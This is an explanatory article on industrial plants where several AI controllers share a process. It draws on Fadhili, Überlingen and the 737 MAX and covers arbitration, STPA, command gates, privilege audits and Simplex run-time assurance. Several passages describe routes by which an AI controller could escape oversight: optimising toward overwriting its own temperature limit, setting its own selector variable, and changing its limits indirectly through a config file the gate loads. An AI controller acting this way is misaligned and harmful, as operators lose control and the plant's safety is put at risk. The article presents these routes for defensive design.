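# Multiple AI controllers in one facility: keeping a subordinate system from running operations without human oversight

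## How facilities are controlled and where AI controllers sit

Chemical works, power stations, gas plants and large buildings run on automatic control. Machines read temperatures, pressures and flows, open valves and start pumps, while a few people in a control room watch and step in when something looks wrong. For most of the field's history, these machines followed fixed rules that engineers wrote and other engineers could read. More recently, some companies have used machine-learning systems to control real equipment, and at least one gas plant now has several of them acting on the same process.

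When one AI controller can direct or check another, a plant's designers have to ask whether the subordinate controller could end up running the process with nobody able to stop it. The answer depends largely on which people and controllers can command each valve, and how fast, so this section starts with ordinary control systems.

### The control loop

A controller is any device or program that reads sensors and sends commands to equipment. It compares a sensor's measurement, such as the temperature of a vessel, with a setpoint, the target value it has to hold. It then commands an actuator, such as a valve, pump or breaker, which acts on the process. The sensor measures the resulting change, and the loop repeats. A household thermostat works the same way.

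The standard industrial version is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, the command u at time t is

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants. Anyone who wants to know why the valve moved can look them up and redo the calculation.

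### The layers above the loop

A large facility has hundreds or thousands of such loops. Engineers commonly sort the equipment into the numbered levels of the Purdue model, which CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cyber-security agency and its partners abroad, still treats as widely accepted:

- Level 0: the sensors and actuators.
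- Level 1: local controllers, each running a few loops. Many are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers.
- Level 2: supervision of one process or production line, including the screens in the operators' room.
- Level 3: supervision of the whole site, with production scheduling and the database of past measurements.
- Levels 4 and 5: the business systems and company networks.

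CENTUM, a control system from the Japanese manufacturer Yokogawa, is a hardware example of this arrangement. Yokogawa's brochure describes an operator station on a general-purpose Windows computer, a purpose-built field control station that runs the loops, and a duplicated data link between them. A separate safety control station monitors for abnormal conditions. It is part of the protection system, separate equipment used only to bring the process to a safe state (a condition in which it can stay without causing harm) when a limit is crossed. Yokogawa has supplied about 31,000 CENTUM systems in 120 countries, according to AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026), so its design choices affect many plants.

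AI can be used at any level of a facility's control hierarchy, and knowing a system's level is more informative than knowing its label. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* describes how Aramco, the Saudi oil company, uses AI models from the automation company Emerson for refinery planning, where they help choose feedstock blends and forecast yields. A bad plan could cost a lot of money, but planning software does not itself move a valve. Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026) covers Emerson's newer language-model agents, which also work in simulation and planning software, on tasks that a user directs.

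Yokogawa's CENTUM R7.02 went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, according to the company's announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI control block runs inside the field control station and computes commands there, which puts it one step from the valve. The operator follows it on the usual screen, much like a PID loop, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), which is also the source for where the block runs. Le Fil IA publishes machine-written summaries that no human reads first, so these details deserve some caution.

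Product names don't help tell these cases apart. The "Universal Autonomous Control System" that AZoRobotics covers is a PLC, and the company links its autonomy to self-diagnosis and self-repair.

### What a learned controller changes

Most of these learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward, a formula that scores results. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its parameters to favor those that scored well. The result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands. It replaces the PID controller in the loop and uses the same sensors and valves.

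A trained policy can use many measurements at once and move several valves together, whereas a PID loop handles one measurement and one valve. But nobody can work out the policy's output by hand from three constants, as they can with a PID loop. Its behaviour in a given situation depends on whether training covered anything similar. Yokogawa (2025), in announcing an earlier CENTUM release, defined autonomous control AI as a system that can respond to situations it has not met before "to a certain extent". A plant's safety case has to cover situations beyond that extent.

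The reward also needs careful design. Suppose a vessel may range from 80 to 100 °C, and the reward counts steam saved and subtracts points only for leaving that range. Training will teach the controller to hold the temperature just above 80 °C, because nothing in the reward favours the middle of the range. The operators may have wanted 90 °C, with a margin on both sides, but the reward left that out, so the controller is working as it was trained to.

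### The Fadhili gas plant

The clearest case so far of several AI controllers in one facility is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that multiple coordinated agents, all using its reinforcement-learning algorithm FKDPP, directly control acid gas removal there. A liquid amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Cutting running costs therefore means using less amine, steam and electricity.

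The company introduced the agents in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core process of the unit. Before that it built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents in it and evaluated their reliability. It then connected them to the existing CENTUM VP control system in order to use the safety functions that the plant already had. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that engineers tested the agents against a wide range of simulated disturbances, and that the plant's interlocks stayed fully intact. An interlock is a fixed rule, in wiring or simple logic, that blocks an action unless a condition holds. (Engineer Live counts the simulator as the start of the three phases, while the company's own account uses the term for the stepwise introduction in the plant.)

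In its initial results, Yokogawa, the vendor, reported 10 to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions by operators. The announcement gave no baseline or measuring period. The chief executive said the results had "exceeded expectations", though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Engineer Live repeats the same figures. A year later, a Yokogawa executive told the Emirates news agency that demand for autonomous operations was strong and human expertise still essential, but WAM's *ADIPEC 2026* (2026) gives no new figures from Fadhili. The detailed evaluation does not seem to have been published.

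An earlier, smaller installation gives some support. Le Fil IA describes a 35-day trial in early 2022 in which the same algorithm ran two valves on a butadiene distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The plant officially adopted it in 2023 and used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level. That reduction is relative to manual operation, though, so we can't infer from it how the AI would compare with a well-tuned automatic controller.

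The public account of Fadhili omits the details that matter most for oversight. Yokogawa calls the agents "coordinated" without explaining whether one directs the others, what each may command, or what happens when one drops out. The safety argument is that if the agents err, the older interlocks and safety functions underneath them should still work. This design is sensible, but it works only if the agents cannot alter those functions.

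### Google's data centres

Fadhili had a well-known forerunner in data-centre cooling. In 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, and human managers decided whether to apply them. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. From the combinations that met a set of safety constraints, the system picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre. ITWeb reported that the local control system there verified the actions.

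MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", while Google said it worked under the operators' expert supervision. Both can be true, because people no longer approved each action but still watched the system. The often-repeated saving of around 40% dates from the earlier period, when people made the decisions.

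Scholars disagree about what kind of AI this was. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not, because no public primary source has ruled out predictive control, in which a controller forecasts the result of each candidate action and picks the best. The five-minute routine sounds a lot like predictive control with a neural network making the forecasts.

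The follow-up is better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments at two commercial facilities, run with the building-management company Trane. The experiments saved about 9% and 13% of energy compared with Trane's own rule-based controllers, and comfort stayed about as good as before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts this only as two field experiments, since a lasting rollout would be stronger evidence.

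The same survey uses these experiments to distinguish two kinds of limit, and the distinction applies to any plant. A controller can be built so that it never breaks a limit on its own actions, such as "never open the valve past 60%". Whether it will keep to a limit on future sensor readings, such as "never let the vessel pass 100 °C", can only be predicted, because the readings also depend on the physical process. A safety claim about an AI controller should specify which kind of limit it covers.

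### A steam-heated vessel

An invented example makes the timing concrete. Its figures are illustrative and describe no real plant.

A vessel runs at 90 °C and may range from 80 to 100 °C. Full steam heats it by 4 °C a minute. When the steam stops, the temperature rises another 6 °C because the hot metal keeps releasing heat. At 120 °C the protection system automatically shuts off the steam, which engineers call a trip. At 140 °C the vessel is damaged.

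| Limit (illustrative) | Time to reach it from 90 °C at full steam | Latest time to cut the steam and stay within it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 °C, top of the permitted range | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute (at 94 °C) |
| 120 °C, trip | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes (at 114 °C) |
| 140 °C, damage | 12.5 minutes | 11 minutes (at 134 °C) |

Two AI systems share control. The supervising controller sets targets or limits for another controller or can overrule it. In this case, it chooses the target temperature. The subordinate controller acts within those targets and limits, adjusting the steam valve every 10 seconds. The fallback controller is a plain PID device, simple and well tested, that takes over when the AI controller is removed. An operator watches the screens.

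If the subordinate AI holds the valve fully open from 90 °C, the temperature rises about 0.7 °C with each 10-second step, and the AI issues 45 commands before the trip. The temperature then peaks at 126 °C, which the vessel withstands. If the trip fails, the operator has to cut the steam, and an alarm at 100 °C leaves 8.5 minutes to do so.

### How operation becomes unsupervised

Operation is unsupervised when no human is both watching and able to intervene in time. Either condition can fail on its own. An operator may see the temperature climb and close the valve by hand, but the controller may reopen it 10 seconds later. Another operator may have a working stop button but be at the far end of the site. Even an attentive operator cannot protect this vessel if they need 15 minutes to act. By this definition, an autonomous controller can be well supervised, as Google claimed its own was.

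A facility can get there by three routes, and they call for different defences.

**Delegation that nobody reviews** is probably the most common route. For example, a plant gives the subordinate AI authority over the steam valve for a trial. Authority here means the enforced ability to command a given actuator, not permission written in a policy. An engineer watches the screen for a month, the trial goes well, and the engineer returns to other work, but the AI keeps its authority. This is more worrying than Google's announced move from advice to direct control because no one ever decides on the change. Yokogawa counts fewer manual interventions among the benefits at Fadhili, but the records would look the same whether operators had less need to step in or had stopped paying attention.

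A **takeover** is the passing of authority to another controller, usually because the first has failed or stopped communicating. Suppose the supervising AI crashes at night and the subordinate AI, as designed, begins to set its own target so that production can continue. If the operator's alarms came through the supervising AI, the screen may keep showing the last good reading while conditions in the vessel change.

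**Action outside the grant.** A controller may issue a command that nobody authorised it to give. The cause can be a fault, such as a configuration error that lets the subordinate AI overwrite its own temperature limit, or an intruder with a stolen engineering password. It can also be the system's pursuit of a goal. If changing the limit saves steam, and saving steam raises the system's score, optimisation will favour changing the limit wherever the system is able to. A general-purpose AI agent with an account on the engineering network might be able to, while a policy whose only output is a valve position is not.

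## Deciding which controller may command what

For every actuator, a plant's engineers have to settle which controllers can command it and which one wins when two of them disagree.

Four parties might send commands to the vessel's steam valve: the operator, the supervising AI, the subordinate AI and the fallback controller. If all four can write to the valve and nobody has decided how to resolve conflicting commands, the latest command stands until another replaces it, and the fastest controller ends up running the process regardless of its official rank. This is why the subordinate AI could reopen the valve so soon after the operator closed it.

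### Hierarchies, priorities and selectors

In a hierarchy, each controller sets the target for the one below, and only the lowest is connected to the valve. The vessel's two AI systems are arranged this way, as are the PID loops that engineers have long stacked in cascade control. Commands cannot conflict at the valve because only one controller sends them. But if the supervising AI lowers the target to 85 °C and the subordinate AI keeps heating, the supervising AI can only send the target again. For this reason, the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, warns engineers not to confuse control with obedience. It adds that a chain of command can slow the upper controller's reactions and makes it depend on the lower one.

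A bypass gets around this. In the handbook's example, pilots normally brake through an automatic system but can work the brakes directly in an emergency. But the valve can then receive commands from either the pilots or the automatic system, so the design needs a rule for choosing between them.

The simplest rule is a fixed priority. Every controller sends its command to an arbiter, a small device beside the valve, which passes on only the command from the highest-ranked sender. If the operator ranks highest, the operator's "close" command holds until the operator withdraws it. But a higher-ranked controller overrides the others even when it is wrong. A supervising AI with a faulty sensor could hold the valve open while a subordinate AI with the correct temperature was commanding it to close.

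When adjusting equipment in one direction is always safer, the arbiter can rank the commands instead of the controllers that send them. For the steam valve, it would pass on the smallest opening requested, so any controller could reduce the heating but none could increase it alone. An overcautious controller would then reduce production. The rule also doesn't suit equipment such as a boiler's water supply, where too little and too much water are both dangerous.

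A selector lets one controller at a time command a piece of equipment, which ignores conflicting commands from any other source. Many plant motors have a hand/off/auto switch. In "hand" the motor follows the buttons beside it, in "off" it stays still, and in "auto" it follows the control system. Similarly, a local/remote switch selects either a panel at the equipment or the control room.

Robot safety standards have a strict rule called single point of control. Under ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, once a person has taken local control with the handheld teaching unit, no other source may start the robot moving or change the local control selection. The ban on changing the selection matters a great deal for AI controllers, because if the selector is a software variable that the subordinate AI can write to, the AI can give itself authority. A physical switch that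 breaks the connection carrying the AI's commands avoids this problem, but someone has to go to the switch to operate it.

People can also lose track of a selector's position. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. The pilot had switched off his flight director, a display that guides steering, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have controlled the airspeed. The copilot's was still on, so the aircraft entered a different descent mode, which contributed to the crash. Leveson argues that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers share a process or where their areas meet. There, each party may believe that another is in charge, and then nobody sends the command.

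### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. Each crew had obeyed the authority it had been trained to put first.

The two authorities were the air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS, a collision-avoidance device in each aircraft. When two aircraft get too close, their devices coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the sequence. The aircraft were at the same altitude when the controller told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot objected that TCAS indicated a climb, and the commander replied that the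 controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order. The Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions. The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller, alone on the night shift, was busy at a second workstation ten feet away. Maintenance had taken the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system out of service. A colleague in Karlsruhe who had received a warning rang three times without getting through.

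BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, identifies the immediate causes of the collision as the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. It also lists deeper causes, including incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing operator's manual followed American guidance that gave priority to TCAS.

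The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had ranked the controller and TCAS the same way. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, though the controller's order came too late for normal separation. If both had put TCAS first, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Because the crews used different rankings, both aircraft descended.

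This had nearly happened in January 2001, when a Japan Air Lines 747 descended on a mistaken order from the ground, although its TCAS had told it to climb. A DC-10 was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The planes missed each other, but the 747's last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on board.

In October 2002 the German investigators asked the international aviation organisation ICAO to give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's everywhere. Leveson points out that a pilot may not follow such a fixed rule, which creates a new failure to plan for. She also reports that the designers of TCAS knew that leaving controllers without its instructions might cause trouble, but accepted this for technical reasons. The investigators later recommended sending the instructions to controllers.

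A plant with several AI controllers can keep the order of priority in one arbiter at the valve, so that the ranking isn't split among separate copies in the controllers. The operator and every controller should be able to see which command the arbiter has passed to the valve.

### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find such conflicts on paper. The analyst first states the hazards as conditions of the whole system, such as "the vessel exceeds 100 °C". The analyst then draws the control structure, placing each controller above the things it controls, with downward arrows for commands and upward arrows for feedback.

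In the drawing for the vessel, the operator goes at the top, then the supervising AI, then the subordinate AI, with the valve and vessel at the bottom. A second arrow runs from the operator straight to the valve, for manual control. If the operator's temperature reading comes from the supervising AI, the drawing shows a manual command without independent feedback, so the operator could close the valve but might not know when to. The *STPA Handbook* lists this among the flaws that a drawing can expose, along with feedback that reaches someone unable to act on it and two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one component with no way to resolve the conflict.

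For each command, the analyst then asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe for the command to be missing, wrong, mistimed, or held for too long or too short a time. The table lists the results for the subordinate AI's steam commands, using the illustrative figures from the vessel.

| Fault in the command | Example | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The AI never closes a fully open valve. The vessel reaches the trip at 120 °C and peaks at 126 °C. | At full steam, close the valve by 94 °C. |
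| Wrong | The AI opens the valve while a worker has it closed for a repair. | Send no steam command while the selector is in "local". |
| Mistimed | The AI uses a reading that is one minute old and closes the valve at 98 °C instead of 94 °C. The vessel peaks at 104 °C. | Act only on readings less than 10 seconds old. |
| Held too long | The AI warms the vessel from 82 °C at full steam for 5 minutes instead of 3. It peaks at 108 °C. | End full steam in time to stop at 94 °C. |

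Whether a command is unsafe depends mostly on the circumstances. "Open the valve" is a good command unless someone is repairing the pipe. The handbook also tells analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. The first row therefore stays, even though the vessel has a trip.

Leveson compared STPA with an analysis of TCAS by MITRE, an American research organisation. MITRE had drawn a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it. The tree had nearly 300 boxes for one hazard, a near mid-air collision, but it omitted the combination behind the Überlingen collision, which the STPA analysis included. Leveson admits that she already knew about the accident, and she was judging her own method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often STPA finds what other methods miss. It does show that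 a large and careful analysis can overlook conflicting orders when no step requires the analyst to look for them.

### Gates between the controllers and the equipment

The rules that STPA produces have to be enforced. A gate can do this. It is a device or program that checks a controller's commands before they reach the equipment. A gate offers no protection if the controller can change the gate's settings, so it should run on separate hardware, with settings that no AI controller can change.

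| Measure | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list, which admits only listed commands | The subordinate AI changing its own temperature limit | A listed valve command at a bad moment |
| Value limit | Any opening above 60% | 60% held until the vessel overheats |
| Rate limit | A jump from 40% to 100% in one step | A slow climb to 100% |
| Separate credentials for each controller | One controller sending commands under another's name | Bad commands from the rightful controller, or from an intruder with its key |
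| Interlock | Steam while the vessel's lid is open | A danger that the rule's author did not foresee, or steam under an open lid if the lid sensor fails |
| One-way data link out of the control network | Every command from outside, over that link | Bad advice that a person then carries out |

An allow-list should permit only what the task requires, so the subordinate AI should be able to set only one number, the valve opening. A language-model agent with an engineer's account might be able to issue hundreds of different commands, and nobody is likely to have thought through all of them.

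Separate credentials also make it possible to tell from the logs whether a person or an AI issued a command. CISA recommends logging an AI system under an identity separate from the usual machine and user accounts. If the AI uses an engineer's login to move a valve, the log records the engineer as having moved it.

The same guidance favours one-way transfers, or transfers through an intermediary, so that an AI system outside the control network can receive data without persistent access to that network. This works well for software that forecasts maintenance or suggests settings, but it can't work for an AI that controls a valve, because that AI has to send commands into the network. CISA advises plants to limit active AI control without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

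### Verification of Request

Between a one-way link and direct control there is room for an AI system that may ask for a change but not make it. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has a procedure for this in its recommendation NE 178, which Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* announced. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, set out the steps from a published account of the draft, so the final text may differ in places:

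1. The outside program proves its identity, and a request server checks that it may make requests.
2. The server tests the request against true-or-false rules that the plant's owner has written.
3. A server translates the general request, such as "stop the inflow", into a change to a particular valve.
4. A second server checks whether the plant is in a fit state, including whether any staff needed for the change are present.
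5. It checks whether the change is still necessary and possible. If a request involves several changes and one of them is impossible, it rejects the whole request.

The servers time-stamp and store every request and every reply. The outside program never communicates with the server that makes the change.

Pakala and Diedrich built a prototype around a single water tank. The outside program can read the tank's data, but it can only ask to open or close the inlet valve, and rewording a request doesn't get around this limit. When it asks to close the valve, the server reads the water level and refuses if the level is below the midpoint between the upper and lower thresholds.

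On the steam-heated vessel, this would probably suit the supervising AI, which might change its target a few times an hour, better than a subordinate AI that requests a new valve position every 10 seconds. It also has two gaps. First, NE 178 calls for plants to automate the acceptance step rather than involve people, so a request can pass from an outside AI to the valve without anyone seeing it. Human approval is a separate safeguard, with its own delays. Second, the server judges requests one at a time unless the owner's rules refer to earlier ones, so a request to raise the target by 2 °C could pass at 90 °C, again at 92 °C and again at 94 °C.

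### Limits on each command and on the total

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how serious that second gap can be. Its automatic anti-stall function, MCAS, lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

During development, Boeing raised the limit on MCAS's movement of the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). But the limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. The Indonesian investigators, whose findings AirInsight reproduced, concluded that repeated activations could move the stabilizer to its maximum deflection unless the crew corrected them adequately. Pulling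 on the control column might then not keep the aircraft level. The pilots and MCAS were commanding the same stabilizer in opposite directions, and neither had priority over the other.

A single bad measurement was enough to start the events that led to the Lion Air crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of the oncoming air, and that the replacement sensor on the aircraft was out of calibration.

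Boeing's hazard assessment missed the combination. The simulator tests never included a movement to the full 2.5 degrees, let alone several in a row. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement as "Major", a rating that ruled out further analysis of how it might fail, according to Bellamy (2019). Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with their trim controls or turn off the automatic movement with two cutout switches. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer.

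The cutout switches are a selector in the sense above, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them. But the flight manual and training didn't mention MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* (2019). A selector is much less useful if its operators don't know which controller to switch off.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to activate only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to bad sensor data. Boeing also limited its total input to an amount that pilots can override with the control column, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*.

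The vessel's valve can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that an opening of 40% holds the vessel at 90 °C and each further percentage point heats it by 1/15 °C a minute, so that a fully open valve heats it by the familiar 4 °C a minute. The gate allows a change of 2 points per command. Thirty permitted commands over five minutes take the valve from 40% to 100%. By then the vessel is at about 100 °C, and it reaches the trip about five minutes later. Without the rate limit it would have reached the trip in 7.5 minutes, so the limit delays the trip by only about 2.5 minutes.

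A better gate would also keep a running total. If v is the valve opening in per cent and t is the time in minutes, the temperature rise is

ΔT = (1/15) · ∫(v − 40) dt

A budget of 60 for the integral allows the temperature to rise by 4 °C, to 94 °C, the cut-off for full steam. On the slow climb just described, the gate would accept 18 commands and refuse the nineteenth, after three minutes.

If the gate only refused, the valve would stay at 76%, where the eighteenth command left it, and the vessel would keep warming by 2.4 °C a minute. The gate also has to move the valve back to 40% itself, which makes it a simple controller with authority over the AI.

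The budget should refill only when the temperature has come back down or an operator has looked at the vessel and reset the budget. It must not refill on a timer. If it refilled while the vessel was still hot, three rounds would add 12 °C, and the design would repeat the fault in MCAS.

Even this total only estimates what is happening in the vessel. Suppose less cold material flows in, so that a valve opening of 30% would now hold the temperature. A valve left at 40% then heats the vessel by 10 °C in 15 minutes without using any of the budget. Even with a limit on commands, the vessel still needs a separate temperature measurement, with a trip that no controller can alter.

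### Access that outlives its purpose

Temporary access that nobody withdraws can undo all these arrangements after engineers finish setting them up. Security specialists call this privilege creep. Leveson describes the same drift in accidents generally, where a series of adaptations moves a system into a high-risk state. Something similar happened during the design of MCAS, when its authority grew and the hazard assessment was not revised to match.

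On the vessel, for example, an engineer might give the supervising AI direct access to the steam valve in March for a week of tests. In May the AI's vendor gets a remote account to fix a fault. In November the subordinate AI keeps reaching its 60% limit on cold mornings, so a shift leader raises the limit to 100% until the weather improves. Each change has a sensible reason, but by the following spring the drawing in the safety file no longer matches the plant.

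An audit can find this if it starts from the equipment rather than the policy. For each valve, pump, setpoint and limit, the auditor lists every account and device that can write to it, using the live settings of the controllers, gates and network. The auditor then confirms the list by attempting writes from each account, on a test system or during a planned shutdown, since a successful test on a running plant would move the valve. Comparing the result with the approved access gives something like this (invented) table:

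| Account | Approved access | Actual write access | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Valve and target | Valve and target | Today |
| Supervising AI | Target | Target and valve | Valve: last March |
| Subordinate AI | Valve, up to 60% | Valve, up to 100% | Today |
| AI vendor | None | Valve, target and all limits | Last May |

The supervising AI and the vendor haven't used their extra access for almost a year, so removing it should affect the plant very little. The subordinate AI uses its extra access daily, which makes it harder to withdraw. The plant may need more steam in winter. If so, someone should redo the hazard analysis for 100% and approve it properly.

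The auditor needs to find indirect access as well as direct access. Suppose the subordinate AI cannot write to its own limit but can edit a server file from which the gate loads its limits every night. The AI can then change its limit in two steps, although no single list of permissions shows this. The auditor has to follow each such chain of access until it reaches an actuator or ends.

AI can also gain access that no one at the plant granted. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI features that may need an internet connection, and advises operators to ask vendors for details about these features and a way to turn them on and off. It also recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, with regular audits.

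Temporary access can carry an expiry time that the gate enforces, so the access ends unless someone decides to renew it. Engineers need to choose that time carefully. If the subordinate AI's permission to control the valve expires at 3 a.m., the fallback controller has to be ready to take over then.

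## A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A gate that has to move the steam valve back itself has become a second controller. Run-time assurance develops this idea by pairing the complex controller that runs the process with a monitor and a fallback controller that can take over. A fixed command limit checks only the commands the AI sends, while run-time assurance also checks whether the fallback could still return the process to safety from the state the AI is moving it toward.

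### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which was about twenty years old when Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) extended it in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, with a simple fallback that engineers have verified in advance. A decision module, made up of a monitor and a switch, determines which of them commands the equipment. In outline, each cycle runs like this:

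1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the process would reach under that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could keep the process within its limits from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the switch passes the AI's command to the actuator. If not, the switch passes the fallback's command instead.

The third step is the most important. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor that waits for the car to break the rule would therefore act too late to prevent the crash.

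Designers therefore work with a smaller set of states, the recoverable region. It contains every state from which the fallback can keep the process within its limits from then on. Let φ(x) be the margin left before the limit in state x, which is negative once the process is past the limit. Let x(t) be the state t minutes after the fallback starts in state x. Then x is recoverable if φ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 0. The edge of this region is the switching condition, as Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certified Control*, a proposal for self-driving cars.

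The region depends on the fallback as well as on the process. A slow fallback has to take over from the AI sooner, just as a car with weak brakes has to start braking further from the wall.

Engineers can calculate the region in advance and store it, which makes the run-time check very quick. The calculation is difficult for a process with many variables, and the usual methods tend to produce a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback in every cycle and check that it reaches a small set of states already known to be safe. This works better for complicated systems, but small errors in the model matter more the further ahead the monitor simulates.

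Neither method requires anyone to understand the AI. The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so a company can retrain the AI without repeating the proof. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Boeing 777 uses the same idea with conventional software, running a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. But Hobbs and colleagues warn against using run-time assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

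### Where to switch on the steam-heated vessel

In the invented vessel, the fallback recovers the process by shutting the steam valve. Suppose that it takes 30 seconds to detect the problem and switch (this figure is illustrative, like the others). At full steam the vessel warms by 4 °C a minute, so it gains 2 °C before the valve closes. Residual heat then adds another 6 °C. To stay under the trip at 120 °C, the switch must come by

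120 − 2 − 6 = 112 °C

Starting from 90 °C at full steam, the vessel reaches 112 °C in 5.5 minutes. Switching at exactly 112 °C leaves no margin, because the temperature then peaks at the 120 °C limit. A real design would switch at a slightly lower temperature to allow for sensor error.

The calculation assumes full steam even when the AI is heating gently, because the monitor has to allow for the worst command that the AI could send before the switch can act. Suppose the vessel is at 113 °C and warming by 1 °C a minute. A monitor that extended the current trend would predict a peak of 113 + 0.5 + 6 = 119.5 °C and leave the AI in control. But the AI sends a new command every 10 seconds. If it opens the valve fully just after the check, the vessel peaks at 121 °C and trips.

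The designers also have to choose which limit the switch protects. To keep the vessel below 100 °C, the top of its permitted range, they would have to switch at 92 °C, only 2 °C above the normal temperature. The fallback would then take over during ordinary fluctuations, and the plant would get little use from its AI. Switching at 112 °C would leave the AI in control during those fluctuations, but the AI could also hold the vessel at 105 °C all night without triggering the fallback. The permitted range therefore needs its own alarm or a gentler intervention.

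### A filter that adjusts the command

A filter is the gentler kind of override. It leaves the AI in control but changes its commands only as much as needed to keep the process recoverable.

The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. For the vessel, with T as the temperature, h = 112 − T. At each step, the filter sends the command closest to the AI's that satisfies the barrier condition

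h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining margin the process may use in one step. If h starts above zero and the condition holds at every step, h cannot fall below zero, because each step leaves at least a fixed fraction of the margin.

With one-minute steps and γ = 0.1, the vessel may use up to a tenth of its remaining margin each minute. The last column uses the earlier rule that a 40% opening holds the temperature steady and each further percentage point adds 1/15 °C a minute.

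| Temperature (illustrative) | Margin h | Permitted rise in the next minute | Largest valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 22 °C | 2.2 °C | 73% |
| 100 °C | 12 °C | 1.2 °C | 58% |
| 110 °C | 2 °C | 0.2 °C | 43% |

If the AI commands 100% at 100 °C, the filter sends 58%. If the AI commands 50%, the filter passes the command unchanged.

This filter is rather strict, since it restrains the AI even at 90 °C, where a minute of full steam does no harm. With γ = 0.5, it would allow full steam up to 104 °C and then tighten quickly. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same general trade-off between gradual intervention that starts early and abrupt intervention that starts near the limit.

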